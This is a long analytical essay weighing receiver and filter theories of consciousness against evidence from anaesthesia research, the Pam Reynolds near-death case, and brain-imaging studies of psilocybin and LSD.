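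Drugs are some of the best evidence against this line of thought. In Becker and colleagues' trial, ketanserin cut short the LSD experience by blocking a receptor, which changed how the volunteers' existing neurons behaved. So a brain can change quickly without gaining or losing cells, and the same might be true of a patient with dementia, though nobody has explained how. Epstein's three possibilities also cover too much, because a transducer theorist can attribute any drug effect to the brain structures that transfer the signal, and a production theorist would look for the cause in the same structures.

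He admits that his theory lacks hard evidence. He hopes to derive exact predictions from it, perhaps about small variations in reaction times, and suggests that the conversion might happen in the claustrum, a thin structure under the cortex. This is more than most receiver theorists offer. If the claustrum were the only connection, disabling it should cut off everything that comes from the Other Side, and researchers could check what remained.

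Mind Matters News' *A Neuroscience Theory That Actually Helps Explain the Brain* welcomes Epstein's theory as an exception to the materialist theories that its writer usually attacks. Epstein may not want this support, because he says that parallel universes would be physical and doesn't believe there is a problem of consciousness to solve. He uses the Other Side to explain where dreams, hallucinations and his mother's imaginary music come from. If he is right, the brain receives mainly the contents of experience, and what makes anyone conscious of them is still an open question.

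### One receiver for each function

A receiver theorist could also say that the brain contains many receivers, each tuned to a different part of the mind. One might handle the desire for rewards, another affection and a third the recognition of faces. Pramipexole would then disturb the first and MDMA the second, which would explain how a drug can change one part of a person's mind and leave the rest as it was.

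Novella considers this reply and argues that, as the receivers multiply, the brain ends up with all the circuitry it would need to produce everything we observe about the mind, which makes the source as unnecessary as the fairy in his wall.

His conclusion doesn't follow from the number of receivers alone. An advertising screen has a separate circuit for every dot, and an engineer can darken any of them, but the advertisement still comes from outside the screen. A brain could likewise have a million separate receivers that all depend on outside signals.

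The argument against the receiver view is much stronger if the brain's circuits can produce thought and character without a signal. Someone who had never seen inside a pocket calculator might suppose that it receives its answers by radio. But if a diagram showed which parts add the tens, and breaking one of them caused exactly the errors we would predict from the diagram, the radio signal would start to look unnecessary. The more accurately we can predict errors from the circuit, the less there is for a signal to explain.

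Neuroscientists are far from having such a diagram for gambling. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, link the compulsions to dopamine receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which carry signals from deep in the brain to regions involved in reward and emotion. Dodd, in *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* (Psychiatric News), suggests that inherited differences in the receptors may explain why only some patients respond to the drugs in this way. Nobody could say why certain patients gambled but had no trouble with sex, alcohol or food. So Novella is too quick to claim that we know enough to rule out the receiver "unequivocally", though the evidence does point against it. The prediction-error theory, if it holds up, explains an attraction to slot machines by how neurons learn, and doesn't require anything to arrive from outside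 the brain.

### If only awareness comes from outside

A receiver theorist can avoid the problem by accepting that the brain makes all the contents of the mind, including its thoughts, moods, desires and moral judgements. On this version, only awareness itself comes from outside, meaning the fact that there is something it is like to have those contents. The Samkhya school of Indian philosophy held a view of this sort many centuries ago. It counted intellect, ego and emotion as parts of nature, and thought that a separate consciousness merely witnesses them.

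Mains electricity would then be a better comparison than the broadcast. When a television plays a film from a disc inside it, a fault in the player can scramble the scenes or skip to a different chapter. The current has nothing to do with the story, but the screen stays dark without it. Pramipexole, atropine and MDMA would all be like changes to the disc or the player. No effect they have on thought or character could count against this view, because it agrees completely with the production view on those matters.

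Most people who like the receiver view probably wouldn't want to accept the consequences of saying that the brain receives only pure awareness and produces thought and character itself. If a man's kindness, memories and sense of humour all come from his brain, then what survives his death is nothing like him. Huxley's Mind at Large would contain no knowledge for the brain to let through. James's medium couldn't learn a stranger's secrets from pure awareness, which doesn't contain any. Bernardo Kastrup couldn't use the richness of psychedelic experience as evidence, since the brain would supply that richness.

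It is also unclear what the outside awareness does. If it never affects the brain, people would talk about their awareness in the same words without it, so their talk would be no evidence that it exists. Many production theorists also struggle to explain how experience affects what neurons do, so this problem doesn't favour either side much. If the awareness does affect the brain, the worries about a hidden influence on the neurons return.

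Still, this is the one version that drugs like pramipexole can't count against. Testing it would require a drug that cuts off awareness itself rather than only changing what a person is aware of. General anaesthetics are the most likely candidates.

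## What anaesthetics do to experience

In *Drugs and the Meaning of Life*, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris (2011) has one objection to the filter and another to the radio, and anaesthetics are a good test of both. He argues that if the brain merely filtered the mind, "loss of brain should yield more mind". Brain damage should then make people think better, and well-chosen damage would be the most reliable spiritual practice. He adds that drugs for anxiety generally work by strengthening the effect of GABA, which quietens parts of the brain. People feel better on these drugs, but he sees no reason to think they would feel better still in a drug-induced coma.

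He objects that people who compare the brain to a radio forget that "we are the music, not the radio". If the brain only receives conscious states, damaging it shouldn't diminish anyone's experience, so the silence of a smashed radio only seems to explain why brain damage impairs people. A woman with a damaged brain might look unconscious to her family while her own experience continued.

The objection to the filter works against someone who thinks the brain only restricts experience. But Harris allows that quietening particular regions might unmask memories or abilities that those regions normally inhibit. A filter theorist can therefore say that psychedelics quieten the regions that restrict experience, while propofol quietens the ones that let it through. This view is possible, but nobody could have used it to predict that propofol would leave people with nothing to report.

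Harris objects that if the brain received consciousness as a radio receives a broadcast, a patient on propofol should still be having experiences. That follows if the patient is the broadcast, which continues when the radio breaks. But William James in effect supposed that her experience is like the sound from the radio, which stops. So Harris has a good argument against anyone who hopes the patient herself goes on having experiences, but not much of one against James.

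### The pilot of the model aeroplane

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen makes a similar objection in a passage from his textbook *Metaphysics*, quoted in Triablogue's *Dualism and model airplanes* (2018). He compares a non-physical mind to a man called Alfred flying a model aeroplane by remote control. If a large hailstone hits the plane, Alfred may lose control of it but stays awake, whereas a blow to his own head may make him pass out.

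Van Inwagen thinks dualists should therefore expect a man struck on the skull to feel a sharp pain, then notice that his body is falling and no longer obeys him. His sensations should then fade, leaving him "floating in darkness", fully conscious and able to wonder what has happened. Van Inwagen says this never happens. Like Churchland, he also thinks dualists should expect alcohol to leave the mind clear.

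In *The Dualist Project and the Remote-Control Objection*, the philosopher Eric Olson (2021) applies the argument to general anaesthesia. Olson argues that a soul has no chemistry for a drug to alter. The drug could cut the soul off from the body, so that the patient couldn't move or feel anything, but any thinking that doesn't involve the body should carry on. He finds dualism mysterious in the same way as a drone operator who can't stay conscious for even a moment unless her drone is intact.

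Olson suggests two answers that dualists could give. One is that the soul might be like a light bulb, with the brain as its power supply, which would explain why an anaesthetic causes unconsciousness. The philosopher Richard Swinburne says something similar. But on this account the brain causes consciousness to occur in a soul rather than receiving it, so the account is a dualist form of the production view. Olson also asks why the brain doesn't think too, if its activity is enough to make a soul think.

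Alternatively, body and soul might each contribute something that isn't thought, and thinking might happen only when the contributions combine, as a duet needs two singers. An anaesthetic would then stop thought by stopping the body's contribution, even if the soul's continued. But the soul's contribution wouldn't be an experience, and Olson admits that nobody knows what it would be. This account therefore doesn't support receiver theorists, who believe that consciousness itself exists without the brain.

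The Triablogue post compares an embodied mind to someone born into virtual reality, who has no awareness apart from the simulation until the simulator is destroyed. But a person whose headset goes black is still awake and sees black. To account for anaesthesia, the comparison has to assume that switching the simulator off for an hour stops all awareness, whereas destroying it makes awareness possible without it, and it gives no reason to assume this.

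The post also says that van Inwagen has his facts wrong, because people who have near-death experiences do find themselves conscious and isolated from their bodies. He is wrong, but a less exotic reason to think so is that people regularly have this experience on ketamine.

### How propofol, xenon and ketamine differ

Propofol, xenon and ketamine can make people equally unresponsive, but they affect the cortex differently. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA. Neurons in different patches of cortex then repeatedly fall silent at different times, which probably stops the patches from communicating.

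Xenon is an inert gas. According to *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015), it strongly increases the flow of potassium through certain channels in neurons, which makes the neurons harder to excite. Large areas of cortex may then fall silent together, as they do in deep sleep. Xenon also blocks the NMDA receptor, ketamine's main target.

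Ketamine doesn't strengthen GABA or the potassium current, and it raises the level of acetylcholine in the cortex. That level is also high during REM sleep, when people nearly always dream. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* likewise compares ketamine to REM sleep, and propofol and xenon to non-REM sleep. Xenon and ketamine both block the NMDA receptor but lead to such different reports, so blocking it can't be enough to stop experience.

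### The complexity index

Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a way of testing a brain without asking its owner anything. It relies on the idea that a conscious brain needs many specialised areas that respond differently from one another but still interact as a whole. Researchers calculate the perturbational complexity index in four steps:

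1. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a pulse that makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response for about 300 milliseconds.
3. From the recording, the researchers estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when, and enter the result in a grid of ones and zeros.
4. They run a compression program on the grid, much as one would zip a file. A grid that is hard to compress contains more information.

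The index is then

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H).

Here L is the number of entries in the grid, and c is the number of distinct patterns the program finds in it. H is the entropy per entry, which depends on the share of ones. A grid with very few ones is always easy to compress, and dividing by H corrects for this. A random grid scores about 1, and a highly repetitive grid scores close to 0.

Suppose someone makes a remark at a dinner party. The index would be low if only her neighbour heard it, or if the whole table groaned in unison. It would be high only if the remark started several different conversations around the table.

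Casali's team took 110 measurements from 32 healthy people who were awake, and the index was always between 0.44 and 0.67. In non-REM sleep, or on midazolam, propofol or xenon, it was between 0.12 and 0.31, so the ranges didn't overlap. In one sleeper, a stronger pulse produced a much bigger response across the cortex, but the index stayed below 0.25. Six people also had a lighter dose of propofol and responded only when someone called their names loudly or shook them gently. Their scores fell in between, at 0.34 to 0.42.

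The index measures more than whether someone can move. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who could communicate reliably only by moving their eyes up and down, scored 0.51 to 0.62. A volunteer in REM sleep scored 0.46 and described a dream on waking.

Sarasso and colleagues then randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to propofol, xenon or ketamine, six to each drug. They measured the index before giving the drug and again once the volunteers were unresponsive. A few minutes after the volunteers recovered, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

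| Drug | Response to the pulse | Average index awake | Average index on the drug | Reports on waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Small, and fades near the coil | 0.50 | 0.24 | No experiences |
| Xenon | Large, but much the same everywhere | 0.47 | 0.17 | No experiences, though one person had a vague impression of feeling something just before waking |
| Ketamine | Widespread and varied, as in waking | 0.48 | 0.44 | Long, vivid dreams in all six people |

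The ketamine dreams had a plot and strong emotions, and had nothing to do with the laboratory. The six people on ketamine were rather like Alfred, awake at the controls of a plane that no longer responded. But unlike Alfred, they had a cortex that was still behaving much as it does in waking life. When the cortex stopped behaving that way, on propofol and xenon, nobody reported such an experience, which is what we would expect if consciousness were part of what the brain does.

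A receiver theorist can reply that a cortex in this condition is still receiving, and the index can't distinguish a brain that produces consciousness from one that simply receives it. The results are much harder to explain for a filter theorist who thinks that a suppressed brain lets more through, because the index changed least in the people who reported the richest experiences.

### What the index can't settle

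Everyone on ketamine dreamed and nobody on the other drugs reported a dream. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) point out in *Dreaming during anaesthesia* that this makes it hard to know whether the high index went with dreaming or just with ketamine.

Their review also describes experiments that avoid this problem by comparing people on the same drug. Researchers repeatedly woke volunteers from sedation with propofol or with dexmedetomidine, a sedative from which people are fairly easy to rouse, and examined the 20 seconds of brain activity before each awakening. On both drugs, several brain regions showed less fast activity relative to slow activity before reports of no experience than before reports of a dream. In a reanalysis, complexity was also lower before reports of no experience on propofol, but not on dexmedetomidine.

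Those recordings didn't use a magnetic pulse, and neither did *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, which also found a fall in complexity. But the two kinds of measurement can disagree. In people having a psychedelic experience on ketamine, *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* found that spontaneous activity became more complex, while the responses evoked by a pulse did not.

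Researchers can only check the index against what people say. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) tested it on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. If some of them had experiences and forgot them, the researchers counted conscious people as unconscious when they set the scale, so a low score can't prove that a patient experienced nothing.

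Sarasso and colleagues think their volunteers probably didn't all forget their dreams, because they were healthy, had taken only one anaesthetic and answered questions within minutes. This argument is less convincing for propofol than it sounds because, as Graham (2017) notes, propofol is a powerful amnesic, and people need less of an anaesthetic to lose their memory than to lose consciousness.

### A free hand

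The review *General Anesthesia* explains the isolated forearm technique, which anaesthetists can use to find the patients who squeeze a hand when asked and later remember nothing. Surgeons often need a patient's muscles relaxed, so the anaesthetist gives a paralysing drug as well as the anaesthetic. Before injecting the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm to keep it out of the forearm. The hand can still move, and the anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call this the current gold standard for detecting awareness of one's surroundings under anaesthesia.

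*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports on 260 patients at six sites. Just after the anaesthetist put a breathing tube into the windpipe, 12 patients squeezed on command, and five of those squeezed a second time to signal pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

Earlier studies had found much higher rates, with a median of 37% in a review by Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012). Age seems to affect the rate. When anaesthetists tried the technique on 338 adults aged 18 to 40, 37 (11%) responded.

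A squeeze is unlikely to be only a reflex, given the second squeeze for pain. As a check, the anaesthetists who tested the younger adults also read them a nonsense statement. Thirteen people responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the reverse. The difference isn't large, but it suggests that most of those who squeezed had understood.

These rates don't apply to a whole operation, because inserting a tube into the windpipe is unusually rousing and happens early. In the younger group, patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the tube went in had less than half the others' odds of responding. Monitors of anaesthetic depth didn't help much to identify the patients who were awake. In the 2017 study, readings averaged 52 in patients who squeezed and 43 in those who didn't, but they varied so widely within each group that many must have overlapped.

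These patients' brains were working well enough for them to hear a sentence, understand it and move a hand, so their cases don't support the idea that a mind can work without the brain.

### Dreams on propofol and dexmedetomidine

Dreams are a more common exception to unconsciousness. Sikka and colleagues reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In the largest clinical studies, only 3 to 8% of patients recalled a dream, but in experiments with healthy volunteers the figure was often 40 to 80%. Across experiments, it ranged from 36 to 93% for dexmedetomidine and from zero, in the study by Sarasso and colleagues, to 77% for propofol. None of the six volunteers given xenon in the Sarasso study reported a dream, but 70% of people given it in another experiment did.

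Patients in hospitals report fewer dreams than participants in laboratories, and Sikka and colleagues think this is probably because they forget more dreams, not because they dream less. Hospital patients often have several drugs at once, wake to noise and pain, and may not see an interviewer until the next day. In their own feasibility study, Sikka and colleagues prepared patients for dreaming, used a propofol-based anaesthetic, kept the room calm as the patients woke and interviewed them immediately. Ninety-three per cent of the patients recalled a dream.

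This is good evidence that many ordinary patients dream and forget, but weaker evidence that they dream during surgery. Someone may come round over several minutes and have the whole dream in the last two, when the brain has largely recovered. Researchers can get closer to the moment by waking volunteers during sedation, but anyone they can wake is less deeply anaesthetised than a surgical patient. Suggestion may also have raised the 93% figure. Patients report more dreams when staff invite them to imagine a favourite place before they go under, and some of them may have been more ready to call a vague impression a dream.

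The dreams are mostly pleasant and rather ordinary, about friends, family, holidays and beaches. Dreams on propofol and dexmedetomidine tend to be simple and static. Ketamine dreams have more movement and are much stranger, and they sometimes include floating outside the body or themes of death.

### Amnesia or absence

A patient who gives a blank report may have had no experience or forgotten it, but she may also have had one that she couldn't show at the time. She may still be able to describe it later, so her report will be blank only if she has forgotten it as well. The 12 patients who squeezed a hand also had an experience and forgot it, but their free hand let them respond at the time.

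The benzodiazepine midazolam is a useful test because it can leave a gap in a patient's memory in two different ways. A modest dose gives twilight sedation. A patient having a camera passed into her stomach may talk to the doctor and complain that it hurts, then ask an hour later when the procedure will start.

At a higher dose she stops responding. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* reports that in this state the brain's response to a magnetic pulse dies away quickly and doesn't spread from where it began, and the complexity index falls to between 0.23 and 0.31.

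Both patients might give the same report in the recovery room, so we can't tell from the report which of them had an experience. But the lightly sedated woman was talking, while the deeply sedated one was silent and distant parts of her cortex seem to have stopped communicating. It is hard to see why midazolam would have done this if it had only prevented her brain from storing memories. A fairer comparison would also measure the index in people who talk while on midazolam and later forget the conversation. If their index stayed high, forgetting alone would be a much less likely explanation for a low score.

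Midazolam can also block the memory of a psychedelic experience without preventing the experience. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* mentions a small pilot study in which researchers used midazolam to block volunteers' memory of a psilocybin trip, and the volunteers could still report on the trip while it was happening.

Midazolam doesn't reliably erase memories of dreams. Sikka and colleagues found four clinical studies in adults in which benzodiazepines such as midazolam were associated with fewer dream reports, and seven in which they made no significant difference. In one experiment, everyone who took midazolam mixed with ketamine recalled a dream. So a strong amnesic can leave some memories intact, and we shouldn't assume that everyone who reports no dream has forgotten one.

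Direct evidence of forgotten experience therefore comes mostly from light sedation and from the minutes around intubation or waking. A patient in the middle of a long operation on a full dose of propofol seems more likely to have had no experience than to have forgotten it, because her behaviour, cortical activity and later report all suggest this. It isn't certain, since the index used to assess her cortex is interpreted using other people's reports.

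### Two replies from the receiver side

A receiver theorist can accept that the patient had no experience and say that only her embodied stream of consciousness stopped, while its source continued. On this reply, propofol and xenon stop the brain from receiving, and ketamine leaves it receiving but cuts it off from the eyes and ears. A light dose of propofol weakens reception, which would explain the intermediate scores.

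This fits all the anaesthetists' findings, but only because, like Schiller's account of lost consciousness, it agrees with the production view about what happens to the patient. If a larger mind was conscious while she was anaesthetised, its experience was not part of her life in any sense she would recognise.

Or a receiver theorist can say that the patient's experience did continue but her brain failed to record it, as Descartes said of deep sleep. On this version, Harris's music plays on. Midazolam makes this more plausible, because it shows that people do have experiences that leave no memory. But the woman who chats through her stomach examination has a brain that is still largely working. Her case is very different from that of a patient whose cortex barely responds beyond the spot that the magnet stimulates.

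The reply also does not easily explain the dreams. If the same mind carries on regardless of the anaesthetic, and the drug affects only what the brain records, it is odd that propofol dreams are so plain and ketamine dreams so bizarre. Even if the drug might distort the record as well as erase it, that would not easily explain why what survives is usually a beach or a family visit, or why people dream more after being told to think of a favourite place. Both are what we would expect if the brain makes dreams out of its own memories.

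Filter theorists need this reply more than anyone if they want to say that experience widens on propofol. Nobody can refute that claim by asking patients, but theorists who make it give up the evidence that made the filter theory attractive, which was that people who had taken drugs later described how much wider their experience had been.

### Pam Reynolds

Receiver theorists need a patient who remembers something that happened while her brain wasn't working. Many people think the American singer Pam Reynolds was one.

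In 1991, surgeons in Phoenix operated on a woman with a large aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery, at the base of her brain. To repair the artery safely, they cooled her body to about 16°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head. They taped her eyes shut and played loud clicks through earphones to monitor her brainstem. Afterwards she described rising out of her body and watching the surgeon use a saw that looked like an electric toothbrush. She also reported hearing a female voice say that her blood vessels were small, then travelling towards a light and meeting dead relatives. The cardiologist Michael Sabom, who told her story in his 1998 book *Light and Death*, found that her accounts of the saw and the remark matched what had happened.

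The dispute is mainly about when Reynolds's experiences happened. The surgeon used the saw, and his colleague made the remark, about two hours before the team stopped her heart. She was already under general anaesthesia, but she was still warm and blood was still reaching her brain. She also remembered hearing a song that was playing while the surgeons closed her wounds, after her heart had restarted. No evidence shows that her experience of the light and the relatives happened while her heart was stopped.

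The anaesthetist Gerald Woerlee has argued that Reynolds was briefly aware during the operation, heard the saw and the conversation, and formed a mental picture from what she heard. Her defenders answer that the clicks should have drowned out any voices and that she couldn't have seen the saw with her eyes taped. The objection about the clicks is fair, since Woerlee's explanation requires her to have heard speech through them. The saw is easier to explain, because it would have been loud against her skull, and someone who had heard a dentist's drill might guess at a similar shape.

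It isn't very surprising for a patient to be aware during surgery and remember it. Graham gives a rate of 0.1 to 0.2% when researchers interview patients carefully, or one to two thousand per million operations. Very few of these patients have an operation as dramatic as Reynolds's, but we have heard of her because her case was so unusual. Patients on ketamine also describe leaving their bodies, so the experience isn't unique to people near death.

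So even if every detail of her story is accurate, her heart was beating during the events that other people could confirm. Other near-death reports from under anaesthesia are also hard to time, because a patient who has been unresponsive for hours can't tell when an experience happened. Surgeons could get better evidence by playing a randomly chosen word through the earphones only while the heart was stopped and the brain was electrically silent. If many patients repeated the right word after waking, that would be strong evidence against the production view.

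## Whether psychedelics lower brain activity

The filter view explains the effects of anaesthetics poorly, but its defenders rely mainly on psychedelics. Bernardo Kastrup's argument from brain scans works only if psychedelics lower brain activity and if a brain that produced experience would need more activity to produce a richer one.

Scientists have no single measure of brain activity. Neurons fire electrical pulses, burn glucose and oxygen, and need a steady supply of blood, and each kind of scanner detects only some of this. The different measurements usually agree, but a stronger electrical signal doesn't always mean the brain is more active.

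### Blood flow

Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012) published the first scans suggesting that psychedelics lower brain activity, in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*. They measured cerebral blood flow in 15 volunteers with arterial spin labelling, in which the scanner magnetically tags the water in blood on its way to the brain and then measures how much of it arrives. Each volunteer looked at a cross during two 18-minute scans and was injected six minutes into each, with salt water in the first and 2 milligrams of psilocybin in the second. That dose is about as strong as 15 milligrams by mouth, but it works within seconds. Five minutes after the psilocybin injection, the volunteers rated the intensity of the effects at 6.7 out of 10 on average.

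Blood flow fell in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and in parts of the cortex that connect with many other regions, especially the cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex. It didn't rise anywhere. The drop in the posterior cingulate reached 20% in some people. People whose blood flow fell more in the anterior cingulate tended to report a stronger experience, with a correlation of −0.55.

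Psilocybin always came second, so boredom or tiredness might have contributed to the drop. But the researchers also gave another 15 people psilocybin and a placebo on separate days, in a balanced order. They scanned this group with the more common kind of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen levels, and again found only decreases.

Carhart-Harris and his team suggested that these well-connected regions normally constrain the rest of the brain, and compared this to Huxley's reducing valve. They didn't suggest that anything came in from outside. In *This is Your Brain on Drugs*, the neuroscientist Koch called it "utterly unclear" why reduced activity should expand the mind.

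Much of the same team then studied LSD. For *Neural correlates of the LSD experience revealed by multimodal neuroimaging* (2016), Carhart-Harris, Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues injected 20 people with 75 micrograms and got usable blood-flow scans from 15. Blood flow rose in the visual cortex, and the researchers found no significant decreases. People whose blood flow rose more tended to report more complex imagery, with a correlation of 0.64. The two studies differed in several ways. The volunteers on LSD had their eyes closed and were scanned 100 minutes after the injection. The researchers didn't try to explain why the results differed, but they warned that blood flow and glucose use can mislead when a drug might act directly on blood vessels.

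In the largest study, *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow*, Rieser, Gubser and colleagues (2023) scanned 70 people in Zurich 80 to 100 minutes after they swallowed psilocybin or a placebo. On psilocybin, absolute blood flow fell in several regions and rose in none. Relative blood flow, a region's flow divided by the average for the brain's grey matter, rose in some frontal regions and the hippocampus and fell elsewhere.

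These results don't conflict. Suppose average blood flow across the brain falls from 60 units to 54, while flow in one frontal region falls from 60 to 57. That region is getting less blood, but its flow relative to the average has risen from 1 to about 1.06. Kastrup's argument concerns the absolute figures, which fit it well. For psilocybin, Seth and colleagues' 2018 remark that the early decreases hadn't been well replicated now looks too dismissive.

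Psychedelics don't all seem to change blood flow in the same way, though. Psilocybin and mescaline seem to lower it in at least some regions, while LSD and ayahuasca, a brew containing DMT, seem to raise it in others. *Molecular and Functional Imaging Studies of Psychedelic Drug Action* describes a study of 12 men in which mescaline reduced blood flow in the frontal lobe, and one of 15 men in which ayahuasca increased it in the anterior cingulate and the insula. This is awkward for the view that lower activity opens the valve, because people on LSD and ayahuasca have extraordinary experiences too.

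### Glucose

Blood carries glucose to the brain, but blood flow doesn't directly show how much the brain uses. To measure that, researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose that cells take in but can't fully break down, so it builds up where cells use the most glucose. PET studies in the 1990s used this method and found that psilocybin increased glucose use. Rieser and colleagues write that the increases were mainly in frontal regions, including the anterior cingulate, where the 2012 scans showed blood flow falling.

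These results are the opposite of what Huxley expected, since he thought mescaline deprived brain cells of sugar. They are also a problem for Kastrup, because sugar use reflects neurons' activity more directly than blood flow does.

Carhart-Harris and colleagues acknowledged the conflict in 2012 and suggested that timing might explain it. The glucose tracer lasts for hours, so PET shows the effects over a much longer period than their scans did, and activity might drop at first and then rebound. But Rieser's volunteers were later scanned well into their trips, when a rebound should have shown up, and their blood flow was still down. It seems more likely that psilocybin lowers blood flow while glucose use rises, or that one set of measurements is misleading. Measuring both in the same people during the same trip would help show which is right.

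### Rhythms out of step

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects neurons' magnetic fields, so it doesn't rely on blood flow. In *Broadband Cortical Desynchronization Underlies the Human Psychedelic State*, Muthukumaraswamy, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2013) used MEG on 15 men injected with 2 milligrams of psilocybin. The power of the men's brain rhythms fell at frequencies from 1 to 50 cycles a second towards the back of the cortex and from 8 to 100 towards the front. LSD also reduced power in the 2016 study.

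Kastrup takes these reductions as direct evidence of a less active brain. His reading is understandable, since in 2012 Carhart-Harris and his colleagues cited weaker electrical rhythms in rats as support for the idea that psilocybin reduces neural activity. But a year later, Carhart-Harris and Muthukumaraswamy's team instead explained weaker rhythms as a loss of synchrony among neurons.

A crowd clapping in time makes a strong beat that you can hear from the next street. If the people start clapping at different moments, the beat disappears, even if everyone claps as hard and as often as before. An MEG sensor is in the next street. It can't detect a single neuron, only the combined signal of a great many. If N neurons each contribute a signal of strength a, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the power of the combined signal is

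P = N a² [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 neurons and a correlation of 0.02, the part in brackets is about 201. If the correlation halves and every neuron's signal becomes 20% stronger, the part in brackets falls to about 101, while a² rises by 44%. The power drops by about 28%, even though every neuron's signal is stronger.

The equation shows only that power can fall without a fall in activity, but there is some evidence that this happens with psilocybin. Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues fitted a model of a patch of cortex to their recordings, and could explain the weaker rhythms in the posterior cingulate by making the model's deep pyramidal cells more excitable. These large excitatory neurons have many serotonin 2A receptors. *Psilocybin reduces low frequency oscillatory power and neuronal phase-locking* offers more direct evidence, from electrodes that can record single cells in awake rodents.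 After psilocybin, neurons in the anterior cingulate fired less in time with the surrounding rhythm.

Another possibility is that the rhythms speed up, so power seems to vanish from one frequency because it has moved to another. *LSD reconfigures cortical dynamics through faster brain rhythms and increased fractal dimension* separated the two effects and found that rhythms became both faster and weaker on LSD. So Kastrup is right that the loss of power is real, but it doesn't show that the brain was less active.

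A result from the 2016 LSD study is particularly hard to reconcile with Kastrup's reading. Volunteers who lost more power in the alpha rhythm at the back of the head tended to gain more blood flow in the visual cortex (the correlation between change in alpha power and change in blood flow was −0.59). Kastrup discounted the extra blood flow because MEG showed reductions. But if weaker rhythms simply meant less activity, we'd expect the people who lost the most power to gain the least blood flow. The sample was small and the two scans took place about two hours apart, so the correlation is only suggestive.

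### Rats on psilocybin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acute psilocin increased cortical activity in rat*, injected rats with psilocin, the active form of psilocybin. An hour later they measured EGR1, a protein that neurons make when they have been active, and found more of it across much of the cortex and in the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement and reward.

This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The team examined only six rats for EGR1. They cite research in which the EGR1 gene responded specifically to hallucinogenic drugs that activate the serotonin 2A receptor, so activating the receptor might partly switch on the gene without the neuron firing much more. The same paper reports brain scans of other rats, but those rats were anaesthetised, and the scans measured how closely each spot's signal followed the rest of the brain's, not how active the spot was.

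Fuini, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-dependent changes in global brain activity and functional connectivity*, scanned 48 rats without anaesthesia, after spending five days getting them used to lying still in a mock scanner. During the scan, each rat received either a dummy injection or one of three doses of psilocybin. At higher doses, more of the brain showed an increased signal. In the anterior cingulate, an average of 112 small cubes of tissue showed an increase on the highest dose, against 36 after the dummy injection. The researchers acknowledge that this is inconsistent with the human scans. Rats may respond differently from people, or differences in dose and method may explain the discrepancy. The rat scans also tracked oxygen in the blood, so they depend on the same assumption as the human ones.

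### When blood flow and neurons part ways

That assumption is neurovascular coupling, the link between neural activity and local blood flow. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels bring in extra blood. This usually supplies more oxygen than the neurons need, so the blood there carries more oxygen than before. Functional MRI detects that surplus. If the surplus shrinks, researchers normally infer that the neurons have become less active.

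But a region can use more oxygen while receiving less blood, because neurons take only part of what the blood offers:

oxygen used = blood flow × share extracted × oxygen in arterial blood.

If blood flow falls by 10% and the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts rises from 40% to 46%, oxygen use increases by 3.5%, even though a blood-flow scan shows a clear decrease.

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, looked for this sort of mismatch in 40 people who did sums and recalled events from their lives. In about 40% of the places where the ordinary MRI signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions active when people's minds wander. The network includes the posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, where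 psilocybin's effects on blood flow were among the strongest. The study shows that psilocybin's decreases could be misleading even in a brain whose blood vessels are working normally, but it doesn't show that they are, because nobody in it took a drug and the changes were only a few per cent.

Psilocybin may also disturb the coupling between neural activity and blood flow. The 2012 team tried to rule this out by asking volunteers to hold their breath, which raises carbon dioxide in the blood and widens the brain's vessels. The vessels widened as much on psilocybin as on placebo, so the researchers concluded that the drug hadn't acted directly on them.

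A later experiment on rats suggests that check is inadequate. In *Neurovascular and neuroimaging effects of the hallucinogenic serotonin receptor agonist psilocin* (2015), Spain, Howarth and colleagues stimulated the whiskers of anaesthetised rats with electrical pulses and recorded the neurons' electrical activity and blood flow. After psilocin, two-second bursts at ten pulses a second produced a smaller electrical response from the neurons but a larger rise in blood flow. Yet when the rats breathed extra carbon dioxide, their blood flow increased as usual. So blood vessels can respond normally to carbon dioxide even when their response to neurons has changed.

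The clearest evidence comes from awake mice. In *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2026) showed moving stripes to mice whose neurons had been made to glow when active. Through a glass window in the skull, they watched the same neurons and tiny blood vessels before and after injecting psilocybin. The neurons' response to the stripes didn't change. Blood flow rose as much as before but took longer to settle. A drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor reduced this delay, but not enough for the researchers to be sure the drug had prevented it.

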